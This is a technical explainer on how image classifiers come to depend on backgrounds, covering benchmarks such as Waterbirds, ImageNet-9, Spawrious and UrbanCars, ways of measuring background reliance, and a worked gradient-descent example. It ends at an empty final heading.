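# How image classifiers generalise to unusual backgrounds: data variety, augmentation and model size

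## What it means for a classifier to rely on the background

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns a label, such as "coyote" or "waterbird". Most current classifiers are neural networks. Training adjusts a network's millions of numerical parameters until its outputs match the labels that people have given to a large set of example images. But a photograph of an animal also shows its surroundings, and certain animals tend to appear in certain places, such as cows in pasture and gulls by the sea. A network can therefore learn to predict the label partly from the background. It then does well on photographs that resemble its training set and badly when an animal appears in an unusual place.

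### Animals in unfamiliar places

Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, used photographs of cows to show the problem in a commercial image-tagging service. For cows in an alpine pasture, the service returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, its five most confident tags included "water", "beach" and "seashore" but no animal. Because a few photographs are weak evidence, they measured the effect in their main experiment using images from camera traps, which biologists fix in place in the wild and which take a picture when something warm or moving passes. Camera traps suit this test because the background at each camera hardly changes and no photographer chooses the shot.

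The experiment used 57,868 images from 20 camera locations in the American Southwest, with 15 classes of animal. Ten locations supplied the training images, all taken on even-numbered days. One test set contained images taken at those ten locations on odd-numbered days, and the other contained images from nine locations not used in training. The last location supplied images for tuning. Because all the locations were in one region, the species stayed much the same while the scenery changed.

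The network was a standard one that had already been trained on a large general photo collection. It misclassified 19.06% of the animals at the familiar locations and 41.04% at the new ones, so its error rate more than doubled.

Beery and colleagues repeated the test on images cropped to a tight rectangle around the animal. Error rates fell to 8.14% at familiar locations and 19.56% at new ones. Removing most of the scenery therefore halved the gap between them, from about 22 percentage points to about 11, although the ratio of the two error rates grew. The remaining gap is hard to attribute, because the crops still contain some ground and brush, and a new location can also bring different lighting and a different camera. Each location also has its own mix of species, but the mixes in the two test sets were similar overall, and the researchers doubted that this explained the loss. The study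 therefore measures the effect of changing location, which involves more than a change of background.

Using four times as many images per training location raised accuracy on crops from new locations only from 80.6% to 83.4%. The paper also estimates that a class needs about 10,000 training images to do as well at new locations as it does with 500 at training locations, but the fitted lines behind that estimate explain only about a quarter of the variation, so the factor of 20 is rough. Networks that only had to draw a box around the animal lost far less performance at new locations than networks that had to name it.

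### Why ordinary training rewards the background

The usual training procedure is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which means choosing the parameters that make the average loss over the training images as small as possible:

$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

Here $\theta$ is the network's parameters, $x_i$ is the $i$-th of $n$ images, $y_i$ is its label, and the loss $\ell$ is a number that is small when the network gives the correct label a high probability. In practice, the computer takes a few images, calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss, adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this with the next few images. The formula has no term for birds or lakes, so the network can learn to use any pattern in the pixels that lowers the average loss.

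A dataset called Waterbirds makes this easy to count. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built it by pasting photographed birds onto scenes of land or water. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and *ExMap* (2024), a paper on a method for coping with such correlations, lists how many training images fall under each combination:

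| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

A rule that ignores the bird and answers "waterbird" for water and "landbird" for land is right on 4,555 of the 4,795 images, or 95%. (Always answering "landbird" would get 77%.) A rule based on the bird's shape could get every image right, but ERM need not produce one, because a large network can rely on the background and still has enough parameters to fit the 240 exceptions individually. When Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard network until it labelled every training image correctly, it scored 97.3% on average on new images but only 60.0% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. ERM also doesn't determine which of several equally accurate rules a network learns. In such cases, networks tend to learn the simpler rule, which researchers call simplicity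 bias.

Ordinary testing hides the problem as well. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the training images. If the test images come in the same proportions, a classifier that gets 40% of those birds wrong and nothing else loses less than half a percentage point of accuracy. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, blame the practice of shuffling the data before splitting it into training and test sets, which guarantees that any accidental pattern in how the data was collected appears in both. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, use "shortcut" to mean a rule that does well on the standard test but fails under harder conditions.

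### Features, groups and environments

A duck's bill, feet and body are core features, which are properties of the object itself that determine the label. The water behind the duck is a spurious feature, which predicts the label in the training data but does not determine it, since a mallard in a bamboo forest is still a waterbird.

The word "spurious" is slightly misleading, because waterbirds do spend their time near water, and a birdwatcher trying to identify a distant bird should take the lake into account. Arjovsky and colleagues call a correlation spurious when we do not expect it to hold in the future as it held in the past. By that definition, whether a correlation is spurious depends on where the classifier is meant to be used. Water is a reasonable clue for a classifier that will only ever see images from one lake.

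A group is the set of images that share both a label and a spurious attribute, so two kinds of bird and two kinds of background give the four groups in the table. Waterbirds on land and landbirds on water are minority groups. They are rare in training because waterbirds usually appear on water and landbirds on land.

An environment is a source of data with its own relation between background and label. Arjovsky and colleagues imagine cow photographs from two countries, with green pasture behind 80% of the cows in one and 90% in the other. This difference suggests that pasture is not what makes an animal a cow. For the birds, one could collect photographs at a seaport and again at an inland reservoir. Someone has to note each image's background to sort the images into groups, but sorting them into environments requires only a record of where they came from. The camera traps provide ten training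 environments, one per camera. The Waterbirds training set is a single environment, and its test set is in effect another, with half of each kind of bird on each background.

### Information, representation and dependence

People conclude that a classifier "uses the background" from quite different observations, and these do not imply one another.

Backgrounds may carry information about the label, whether or not a classifier uses it. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, took photographs in nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and vehicle, blacked out or covered the object, and trained networks on what was left. These networks got the class right about 40–50% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Networks can therefore learn a good deal from backgrounds alone, but this result doesn't show whether a network trained on whole photographs does so.

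A network may also represent a feature, meaning that someone can recover it from the network's internal activity. The usual test is to freeze the trained network and train a small classifier, a probe, on the numbers in one of its layers. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) tried this on composite images with an easy digit on top and a harder picture underneath. The lower picture defined the label, but in training the digit always agreed with it. The networks classified images by the digit and scored 0% on the worst group once the halves disagreed. Yet in two of the three versions of the task, a probe could still identify the lower picture with high accuracy, so the networks represented the core feature even though their answers did not depend on it.

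*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) proves that, under certain conditions, a probe will pick up a feature that merely correlates with the one it is meant to detect. Kirichenko and colleagues trained their probes on images in which the digit and the lower picture were unrelated, so the probes had no such correlation to rely on.

The remaining sense is dependence, which means that the prediction changes when the background changes but the bird stays the same. This is the sense that causes errors when a bird appears against an unusual background. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on versions of Waterbirds with a weaker or stronger link between bird and background, then tested each network on the usual scenes and on birds against plain grey.

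| Training images whose background matches the bird | Worst group, usual scenes | Worst group, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94% |

The values in the right-hand column barely change. Even the network trained without any waterbirds on land could tell the birds apart once the background was removed. The researchers also found that a network's score for each class is close to the sum of one part from the bird and one from the background. That would explain why the networks can identify birds on grey, where the bird's part determines the result, but can make mistakes when a misleading background's part outweighs the bird's.

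The networks had been pretrained on a general photo collection, so some of their ability to recognise birds may predate their training on Waterbirds, although the same team reports similar results elsewhere without pretraining. Their worst-group accuracy of 73.8% is also well above the 60.0% from Sagawa and colleagues, whose own ERM runs ranged from 6.7% after a single pass through the data to 60.0% after 300 passes. Worst-group accuracy therefore depends on the training recipe as much as on the dataset. *Even Small Correlation and Diversity Shifts Pose Dataset-Bias Issues* (2023), which included skin-cancer images among its tests, supports the qualitative finding that models learn the robust features but still use the spurious ones whenever a test image contains them.

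### What counts as an unusual background

The mildest case is a rare pairing, such as the 56 waterbirds on land. The training set still has some counterexamples to the background rule, and one can give them more weight.

Reweighting cannot help when a pairing never appears in training, because there are no examples of it to weight more heavily. The training images include both kinds of bird and both backgrounds, but no waterbird on land, and the background rule is as accurate on them as the shape rule. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) gives a simple example in which every square is red, every ellipse yellow and every heart blue. Shape and colour predict the labels equally well, so neither a person nor ERM can determine from these images and labels which one the labels name.

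A test image may also have a kind of background that never appears in training, such as airport tarmac behind a waterbird. Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021) call this unseen data shift in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*. They require the training set to contain at least two other values of the attribute, because a network trained only on lake backgrounds has no variation from which to learn to ignore the scenery. The new camera locations in the desert Southwest roughly fit this category, though the scrub looks similar from one location to another.

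The literature does not always distinguish the missing pairing from the missing background. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "attribute generalization" for cases where an attribute has zero probability in training, given the label and the core features. This covers both the missing pairing and the missing background. The paper places NICO++ under this heading, along with other datasets. NICO++ has 60 classes and six attributes, and its smallest group has no training images.

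A background the model has never seen may do less damage than a familiar one associated with the wrong class. *Even Small Correlation and Diversity Shifts Pose Dataset-Bias Issues* found that unfamiliar patterns in the test images can reduce a model's reliance on spurious correlations, a result it describes as counter-intuitive. The result is less surprising if each class score is roughly the sum of contributions from the object and the background, because a lake behind a landbird adds a lot to the wrong class's score, while tarmac may not add much to any class's score.

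### Where it has mattered

Biologists who monitor wildlife would like to train a classifier once and use it wherever they set up cameras. Beery, Morris and Yang (2019), in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, report that accuracy sometimes falls "catastrophically" in a new region, which they attribute to both the changed backgrounds and species absent from the classifier's training data. They propose combining a general animal detector with a classifier that each project trains for its own region on a smaller set of labelled images. Generalising across regions was still a research problem in 2026, when *WildIng* presented a model designed for it and tested the model on the Terra Incognita photographs and others from the African savanna.

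In medical imaging, the "background" can be a piece of equipment. Kirichenko and colleagues cite work by Zech and others on networks that learned to recognise pneumonia in chest X-rays partly from metal tokens specific to each hospital. In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) describe a case from Oakden-Rayner and others that resembles the bird example. Doctors treat pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, by inserting a drain into the chest, so many of the X-rays labelled "pneumothorax" showed a drain, and models came to rely on it. The models did poorly on patients who had the condition but no drain yet, who were the ones still in need of a diagnosis.

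## How reliance on the background is measured

Ordinary photographs rarely isolate the effect of the background, because few of them show the same object in the same pose in different places. Many tests therefore use composite images, in which a program cuts an object out of its photograph and pastes it onto another scene. If the prediction then changes, the cause is either the new scene or the cutting and pasting, and a good test has to distinguish between them.

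### ImageNet-9

Xiao and colleagues built ImageNet-9 to measure how much classifiers rely on the background. They started from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that researchers use to train and compare classifiers. Its photographs are sorted into 1,000 narrow classes, and some come with a bounding box, a rectangle that marks where the object is. Few narrow classes had enough images with bounding boxes, so the team merged related classes into nine broad ones: dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore (other than dogs), insect, instrument, primate and fish. The dog class combines 116 narrow classes and the fish class 16. Each broad class has 5,045 training images and 450 test images, all with exactly one bounding box.

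The researchers separated each object from its scene with GrabCut, an algorithm that traces the outline of the object inside a box. They discarded images on which it failed. They also checked the test images by hand and removed cut-outs that missed the object or kept much of the scene. They then made seven altered versions of the remaining photographs.

| Version | Object | Background |
|---|---|---|
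| Original | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Only-BG-B | Black rectangle | Unchanged |
| Only-BG-T | Rectangle filled with background | Unchanged |
| No-FG | Black silhouette | Unchanged |
| Only-FG | Unchanged | Black |
| Mixed-Same | Unchanged | From a random image of the same class |
| Mixed-Rand | Unchanged | From a random image of a random class |
| Mixed-Next | Unchanged | From a random image of the next class in the list |

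For Only-BG-T, the program takes the largest strip of background outside the box, repeats it until it covers the whole picture, and fills the hole with the result. Neural networks can fill holes more convincingly, but Xiao and colleagues avoided them because a network that had learned to expect insects on flowers might paint one into the hole. The three mixed versions take their backgrounds from Only-BG-T.

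### Why the test needs Mixed-Same

Comparing Original with Mixed-Rand would exaggerate the effect of the background. Cut-outs have rough edges, and a thin rim of the old scene may remain around the object. Either could confuse a network that pays no attention to scenery. Mixed-Same images have the same flaws, but their backgrounds still come from the right class. Xiao and colleagues therefore define the background gap as

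$$\text{BG-gap} = \text{accuracy on Mixed-Same} - \text{accuracy on Mixed-Rand}$$

They calculated it for networks trained on all of ImageNet and for networks trained on IN-9L, which contains only the nine broad classes but has about four times as many images as ImageNet-9. These are the results for ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, meaning one that passes small learned filters across the image:

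| Training set | Original | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | BG-gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 96.2% | 82.3% | 76.3% | 6.0 points |
| IN-9L | 96.3% | 89.9% | 75.6% | 14.3 points |

The ImageNet-trained network's accuracy is 19.9 points lower on Mixed-Rand than on Original. Moving the object to a different background of the same class accounts for 13.9 of those points, and changing the background's class accounts for the other 6.0. Across all the architectures in the study, the drop from changing the background's class was 6–14 points after training on ImageNet and 13–22 points after training on IN-9L.

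The BG-gap is a network's accuracy on Mixed-Same minus its accuracy on Mixed-Rand. The ImageNet-trained network has less than half the BG-gap of the IN-9L network, but the two are about equally accurate on Mixed-Rand, where the background is misleading. The gap is smaller mainly because the ImageNet-trained network benefits less from a background of the right class on Mixed-Same. Xiao and colleagues interpret this as weaker dependence on backgrounds. The scores on backgrounds alone support that interpretation, with the ImageNet-trained network scoring 17.8% on Only-BG-T and the IN-9L network 43.6%.

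If anything, the BG-gap understates how much networks use backgrounds. Mixed-Same treats all bird backgrounds as equivalent, so a duck may end up in front of a forest, and any resulting error counts as an effect of pasting rather than of the background. Mixed-Rand images also keep a rim of the original background around each cut-out, which still favours the right class. A network trained on Mixed-Rand provides a check on the measure. Its gap should be close to zero because backgrounds were useless during training, and it scored 71.3% on Mixed-Same and 71.5% on Mixed-Rand.

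### Backgrounds alone and the worst backgrounds

Some of the 40–50% accuracy that Xiao and colleagues obtained from backgrounds alone might come from the black rectangle that replaced the object, because it reveals the object's size, which carries some information about class. To measure this effect, they tested background-only images on networks trained without useful backgrounds. A network trained on objects against black scored about 23%, and the one trained on Mixed-Rand scored about 15%. Size therefore explains part of the result, but a good deal of it comes from the scenery.

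No-FG images reveal more about the object than Only-BG-B images, because the black silhouette preserves the object's shape. The IN-9L network scored 55.8% on No-FG and 34.0% on Only-BG-B. A high score on No-FG is therefore weak evidence that a network uses the background.

Images meant to show only the background can also contain objects. If a photograph shows two dogs and only one has a bounding box, blacking out that box leaves the other dog in the picture. Xiao and colleagues removed such images by hand from the test set, but not from the training set.

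They also searched for the most damaging backgrounds, and for 87.5% of the objects they found at least one that made the classifier name the background's class instead of the object's. The backgrounds varied greatly in their effect. The most damaging insect background led a ResNet-50 to answer "insect" for 52% of non-insect objects. These are worst cases. Random backgrounds do much less harm, and the same kind of network still gets about three quarters of Mixed-Rand images right.

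Another calculation estimates how many images a network can classify correctly only with their original background. The researchers compared a network's predictions on three versions of each image: the original photograph, Mixed-Rand (the object without its usual scene) and Only-BG-T (the scene without the object). The network classified about 35% of images correctly in the original but incorrectly in Mixed-Rand, and the researchers concluded that it needed the background to classify them. The original background misled the network in only about 3% of images.

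The 35% figure is less reliable than the BG-gap because it does not control for the effects of pasting. The network scored 86.0% on Original, 73.8% on Mixed-Same and 53.6% on Mixed-Rand. Its accuracy fell 32 points from Original to Mixed-Rand, and 12 of those points were lost between Original and Mixed-Same, so part of the 35% probably reflects damage from cutting and pasting.

ImageNet-trained networks with higher ordinary accuracy did better on every version of ImageNet-9, including the background-only images, and tended to have smaller BG-gaps. A network can therefore become both better at extracting information from backgrounds and more resistant to misleading ones.

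### Worst-group accuracy and Waterbirds

The BG-gap compares versions of an image. Researchers who train classifiers on deliberately skewed data more often compare groups of images, and report the accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst:

$$\text{WGA}(f) = \min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \frac{1}{|D_g|} \sum_{(x,y) \in D_g} \mathbf{1}[f(x) = y]$$

Here $\mathcal{G}$ is the set of groups, $D_g$ is the set of test images in group $g$, and $f(x)$ is the classifier's answer for image $x$. The bracketed term equals 1 when the answer matches the label $y$ and 0 otherwise. The formula calculates accuracy for each group and keeps the lowest value.

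Waterbirds is the usual dataset for measuring reliance on the background. Sagawa and colleagues took bird photographs from a collection that records each bird's species and outline. They labelled seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, as waterbirds, and all other species as landbirds. They pasted the cut-out birds onto images of oceans and lakes or of bamboo and broadleaf forests. In the training set, about 95% of each kind of bird appears on the matching background. *Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation* (2023) lists a further 1,199 images for tuning and 5,794 for testing. In those two sets, each kind of bird is split evenly between water and land backgrounds, so that there are enough images of the combinations that are rare in training to measure accuracy on them.

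Because the test set has a different mix from the training set, its "average accuracy" depends on a choice of weights. Sagawa and colleagues calculate accuracy in each group and weight the groups by their share of the training set. Consider a classifier that gets every matching image right and 60% of each minority group. Its average under these weights is

$$0.95 \times 100\% + 0.05 \times 60\% = 98\%$$

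If each of the four groups counted equally, the same predictions would average 80%. Actual results follow this pattern. In *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts* (2023), a network trained by ERM scored 98.1% when groups were weighted by their share of the training set, 88.1% when they were weighted equally, and 70.7% on its worst group. The network that Sagawa and colleagues stopped after one pass through the data averaged 93.8% but scored 6.7% on its worst group.

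Averages from different papers are therefore hard to compare. In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, Roder and Schweighofer (2026) report plain accuracy on the test set, arguing that training-set weights make little sense when the training and test sets contain different groups. A network they trained without any minority images had a worst-group accuracy of 33.4%, compared with 74.9% for training on all four groups. Random guessing between two kinds of bird would get 50%, so the network was usually following the background on that group.

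Worst-group accuracy is noisier than overall accuracy. In Roder and Schweighofer's five runs with the full training set, the reported spread was 3.3 points for the worst group and 0.4 for overall accuracy. Worst-group accuracy also requires someone to record the background of every test image, and it can only reveal failures in the groups that person has defined. When *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of species within the minority group, most of the methods it compared lost a noticeable amount of worst-group accuracy, so a good score can depend on which waterbirds appear on land. The same paper includes results on "Corrected Waterbirds", a version of the dataset with corrected labels, so at least some of the errors in earlier work were due to the dataset.

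A low score may not be entirely due to the background. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained on a version of Waterbirds with no link between bird and background, worst-group accuracy was still 91.9%. That is a more realistic ceiling than 100% for judging how much the correlation lowers accuracy.

### Spawrious and generated images

Waterbirds has only two labels and two kinds of background, and its birds can look out of place in their new scenery. For *Spawrious*, Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) instead generated images with Stable Diffusion, a program that makes pictures from written descriptions. Their prompts specified a dog's breed, fur colour and pose, along with the location and time of day. A second program captioned each picture, and the researchers kept only those whose captions contained key words such as "dog". This removed pictures without a dog but would not necessarily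 remove pictures of the wrong breed. The collection has about 152,000 images of bulldogs, dachshunds, labradors and corgis in six kinds of location.

In the one-to-one tasks, each breed has its own usual background during training, and a small share of all breeds appear on a common one. At test time, every breed moves to a place that the classifier has seen only with another breed or has not seen at all. The hard version uses these places:

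| Breed | Usual background in training | Common background | Test background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulldog | Jungle | Beach | Mountain |
| Dachshund | Mountain | Beach | Snow |
| Labrador | Snow | Beach | Desert |
| Corgi | Desert | Beach | Jungle |

Each breed appears on its usual background in 97% of its images in one training environment and 87% in the other. A method that compares environments can use this difference as a sign that the correlation between breed and background is unstable.

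In the many-to-many tasks, pairs of breeds share pairs of backgrounds. In the hard version, bulldogs and dachshunds appear on beaches in one training environment and in snow in the other, while labradors and corgis appear on mountains and in deserts. During training, the background identifies which pair a dog belongs to, but a classifier needs features of the dog itself to distinguish the two breeds in that pair. At test time, the two pairs swap backgrounds.

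All the training methods that Lynch and colleagues tried scored 98–99% on new images with the training backgrounds. When the backgrounds changed, a ResNet-50 trained by ERM scored 77.5%, 76.6% and 71.3% on the easy, medium and hard one-to-one tasks, and 83.8%, 53.1% and 58.7% on the many-to-many ones. Random guessing would score 25%. The researchers assigned the difficulty levels according to how well an ERM classifier did, so the names mean little in themselves, and this network scored lower on the medium many-to-many task than on the hard one.

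Spawrious uses generated pictures, which have no pasted edges, and researchers can make as many as they like of any combination of breed and background. But each picture has a different dog, so researchers cannot change only the background, as they can with ImageNet-9. The evidence that the background causes errors comes instead from which breeds are confused. In the hard one-to-one task, classifiers most often mistook dachshunds for labradors, and the test dachshunds stood in snow, as the labradors had in training. Spawrious also has equal numbers of every breed, whereas landbirds greatly outnumber waterbirds in Waterbirds. Lynch and colleagues cite work by Idrissi and others in which balancing the classes was enough to remove most of the difficulty.

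### UrbanCars and combined clues

Backgrounds often come with other clues, such as objects typical of a place. UrbanCars tests two clues at once. As Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) describe it in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, each image combines a cut-out car with a second object and a background. The classifier must tell urban cars, such as compacts and sedans, from country cars, such as pickups and jeeps. The background and the second object, such as a traffic light or a cow, can each be urban or rural. Combined with the two types of car, this gives eight groups.

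*Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) reports how a ResNet-50 trained by ERM does when these clues conflict with the car:

| Clues that conflict with the car | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Background only | −8.3 points |
| Second object only | −10.1 points |
| Both | −61.4 points |

The classifier is 98.5% accurate on images with the usual correlations. When the background and the other clue both conflict with the car, accuracy falls to about 37%, on a task where guessing gets 50%. The losses when only one clue conflicts add up to 18.4 points, less than a third of the loss when both do. The classifier's worst-group accuracy is 20.0%. This pattern would make sense if a class score were roughly a sum of contributions, with the car usually outweighing one misleading clue but not two. A test that varied only the background would miss most of this loss in accuracy.

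Composites also let researchers measure dependence directly by swapping one element, keeping the rest the same, and counting how often the answer changes. In *Peel, Don't Whack*, swapping the background changed 22.9% of this network's answers, and swapping the second object changed 18.0%.

### ImageNet-BG

The datasets so far have between two and nine labels. In *ImageNet-BG*, Piekarek and Szyc (2025) tested existing ImageNet classifiers on a much wider range of objects. They placed object cut-outs from ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet with object outlines, on real scenes and textures or on abstract backgrounds (white, black or random noise). The test set has 434,121 images, including the unaltered ones. People also rated how well the cut-outs in each class work on a new background, considering their size, detail and cropping.

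The table gives accuracy on the unaltered photographs and the points lost on new backgrounds. The last column includes only the classes with the highest human rating. The last three networks are transformers, which divide an image into patches and learn how the patches relate. MaxViT-T also uses convolutions.

| Network | Unaltered | Loss, abstract | Loss, real | Loss, real, best-rated classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
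| AlexNet | 58.1% | 20.2 | 25.4 | 22.4 |
| MobileNetV3 | 75.8% | 14.9 | 24.3 | 19.0 |
| ResNet-152 | 80.6% | 11.1 | 14.2 | 9.3 |
| EfficientNetV2-M | 84.3% | 8.2 | 12.0 | 7.8 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 84.8% | 5.3 | 9.5 | 4.9 |
| ViT-L | 81.8% | 11.4 | 18.0 | 12.3 |
| SwinV2-B | 83.6% | 8.6 | 12.9 | 7.7 |
| MaxViT-T | 84.5% | 8.1 | 11.7 | 6.6 |

Neither convolutional networks nor transformers have a clear advantage. ConvNeXt-L, a convolutional network, lost the least accuracy, while ViT-L, a transformer, lost more than the less accurate ResNet-152. Networks with higher accuracy on unaltered images generally lost less, but the relation is loose, with ViT-L and MobileNetV3 as exceptions.

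Unlike BG-gaps, these losses are measured against accuracy on untouched photographs, so they include any harm from cutting and pasting. The abstract backgrounds are a partial control, since a white background has no scene to mislead the classifier. ViT-L lost 6.6 more points on real backgrounds than on abstract ones, and ConvNeXt-L lost 4.2 more. Some of that extra loss may come from visual clutter rather than from learned associations between scenes and labels.

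The choice of classes matters nearly as much as the choice of network. Averaged over the networks, accuracy on real backgrounds fell from 95.6% to 15.4% for rugby balls and from 73.7% to 0.4% for neck braces. A neck brace without a neck is hard for people to recognise too, and the human raters gave that class a low score. Such cases provide little evidence about spurious correlations. But Piekarek and Szyc report that, for selected networks, accuracy also fell from 83.3% to 31.5% for buckles, one of the best-rated classes.

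Some classes improved on new backgrounds. On real scenes, accuracy rose from 62.2% to 80.1% for loudspeakers and from 16.9% to 26.4% for notebooks. This is probably because the original photographs show several objects, any of which could be the labelled one. Moving the notebook to a new background removes the desk and the computer, which makes the label less ambiguous. When accuracy is averaged over classes, gains from clearer labels can therefore hide losses from missing context.

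### What natural photographs add

Classifiers rarely handle cut-outs in practice, so researchers also want tests with real photographs. For ObjectNet, which Barbu and others released in 2019, crowd workers photographed household objects with a phone app that varied the background, the object's rotation and the camera's viewpoint. Its creators intended it only for testing. According to *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022), 113 of its classes, with 18,574 images in total, also occur in ImageNet.

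*ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) reports that classifiers do about 40–45% worse on ObjectNet than on ImageNet. This shows how badly they handle unfamiliar pictures, but the whole loss can't be attributed to backgrounds, because rotation and viewpoint change as well. The choice of objects was also limited, since people had to own them and be able to move them, and they could not be very large, very small, fragile or dangerous. Many ObjectNet pictures contain several objects, whereas ImageNet pictures often show one. If a photograph labelled "teapot" also shows a chair, a classifier that answers "chair" is marked wrong even though it has named an object in the picture. Both papers use boxes drawn around the labelled objects, which at least show which object the label refers to.

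ImageNet-A raises similar difficulties. Its creators chose its 7,500 unaltered photographs, which cover 200 classes, because a ResNet-50 had failed on them. Li, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models*, noticed that the objects are often small and the backgrounds cluttered or unusual for the object, as when a stingray is photographed out of the water. To test whether this affected accuracy, they combined classifiers with object detectors, which first locate an object and then name it. With images of the same size, one network's accuracy rose from 7.4% to 22.3%. The accuracy of a much stronger network, EfficientNet-B7, rose from 38.1% to 45.7%.

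Locating the object helps, but most of the errors remain. The gain is hard to interpret because a detector enlarges a small object as well as removing the scenery around it, and because the detectors were trained with bounding boxes, which ordinary classifiers are not. Even when Li and colleagues cropped the objects by hand, classifiers did much worse than skilled human annotators. Unusual backgrounds are one of several things that make these photographs difficult.

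Composites are better for testing whether a background caused an error, but natural photographs give a better estimate of how often a classifier will fail in use. Datasets such as CounterAnimal are meant to offer some of both advantages. CounterAnimal sorts real photographs of the same kinds of animals into those with common backgrounds and those with uncommon ones, though the animals' poses and sizes may still differ between the two groups.

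### When the tests disagree

Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found that a training method that works on one of these datasets often doesn't work on others, which suggests that the datasets don't all measure the same weakness. In results that Yang and colleagues had published for 22 methods, worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds and NICO++ were negatively correlated. The best method on Waterbirds was the second worst on NICO++.

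Bell and colleagues propose three requirements for a useful benchmark. Ordinary training should do worse on some groups than on others, different methods should get different scores, and benchmarks with a similar kind of difficulty should rank methods similarly. To compare the kind of difficulty, they train one network by ERM and another with extra weight on images from small groups, then calculate

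$$K = \log \frac{P(\text{labels of the worst group} \mid \text{images, reweighted network})}{P(\text{labels of the worst group} \mid \text{images, ERM network})}$$

A high $K$ means that discouraging use of the spurious feature makes the correct labels in the worst group much more probable, so the correlation was a large part of the problem. In a check on altered versions of Waterbirds, $K$ rose when the link between bird and background was stronger, and fell when the backgrounds had added noise or were replaced with grey.

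Waterbirds and Citybirds, a copy of it made with urban and rural scenes, both have a $K$ of 1.32 and do well on all three requirements. NICO++ has a $K$ of −0.47, which suggests that its difficulty comes mostly from something other than reliance on the background and would explain why different methods do best on it.

The ImageNetBG benchmark meets none of the three requirements. It comes from ImageNet-9 and, despite its name, is not Piekarek and Szyc's dataset. Bell and colleagues identify it with the unaltered IN-9L photographs. An ERM network's accuracy hardly varied between the benchmark's groups, with a standard deviation of 0.65 points compared with 12.65 for Waterbirds. Worst-group accuracy on ImageNetBG is therefore a poor way to rank training methods. This does not affect the BG-gap, which compares Mixed-Same with Mixed-Rand and does not need a worst group.

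Bell and colleagues recommend calculating $K$ on a new dataset and choosing a method that does well on the benchmark with the most similar $K$. Calculating $K$ requires labels for the spurious feature, and errors in those labels make $K$ less reliable.

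## Why training picks up the background

Both the bird and the background help to lower the loss on Waterbirds, and the bird is more reliable. Networks still learn to depend on the background because gradient descent, the step-by-step procedure for lowering the loss, fits easy features first. Once these have removed most of the error, only a small gradient remains for learning harder ones.

### A worked example with two features

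Suppose a classifier receives only two numbers for each photograph. The bird's shape gives +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and is always right. The background gives +3 for water and −3 for land, and matches the bird in 95% of the training images. The larger number represents a feature that is easier to pick up. The classifier multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results:

$$s = w_{\text{bird}}\,x_{\text{bird}} + w_{\text{bg}}\,x_{\text{bg}}$$

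A positive score means "waterbird". Let the label $y$ be +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird. The usual loss for one image is $\log(1+e^{-ys})$, and the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label is $p = 1/(1+e^{-ys})$. With this loss, gradient descent changes the weight of a feature $x$ in proportion to the average of

$$(1-p)\,y\,x$$

over the training images. An image therefore has little influence on the weights once the classifier gives its correct label a high probability.

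Both weights start at zero, so $p$ is 0.5 for every image. The average push is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 on the bird's weight and 0.5 × 3 × (0.95 − 0.05) = 1.35 on the background's weight. Each feature's part of the score grows at a speed equal to the push times the feature's size, which is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 for the bird and 1.35 × 3 = 4.05 for the background. The background's part grows about eight times as fast, although the background is less reliable.

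If the bird's weight is still close to zero, the background's weight stops growing when $p$ reaches 0.95 on matching images and 0.05 on conflicting ones, because the two groups' pushes on it then cancel. The push on the bird's weight is then 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095, less than a fifth of its starting value. Half of it comes from the conflicting images, which are only 5% of the total.

The bird's weight keeps growing because only the bird can correct the images whose backgrounds conflict with it, and with enough training it overtakes the background's weight. A large network can also correct these images by memorising them, and then training no longer has this reason to increase the bird's weight. If the training set has no conflicting images, the growth of both weights slows together, and the background always contributes nine times as much to the score as the bird. By the time this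 classifier is 99% sure of the matching images, it gives a waterbird on land only about a 2.5% probability of being a waterbird.

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) describes a theoretical account by Pezeshki and others of a similar effect, which they named gradient starvation. In their account, a model trained to minimise the loss learns some predictive features but not others.

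### Ignoring a feature that is always right

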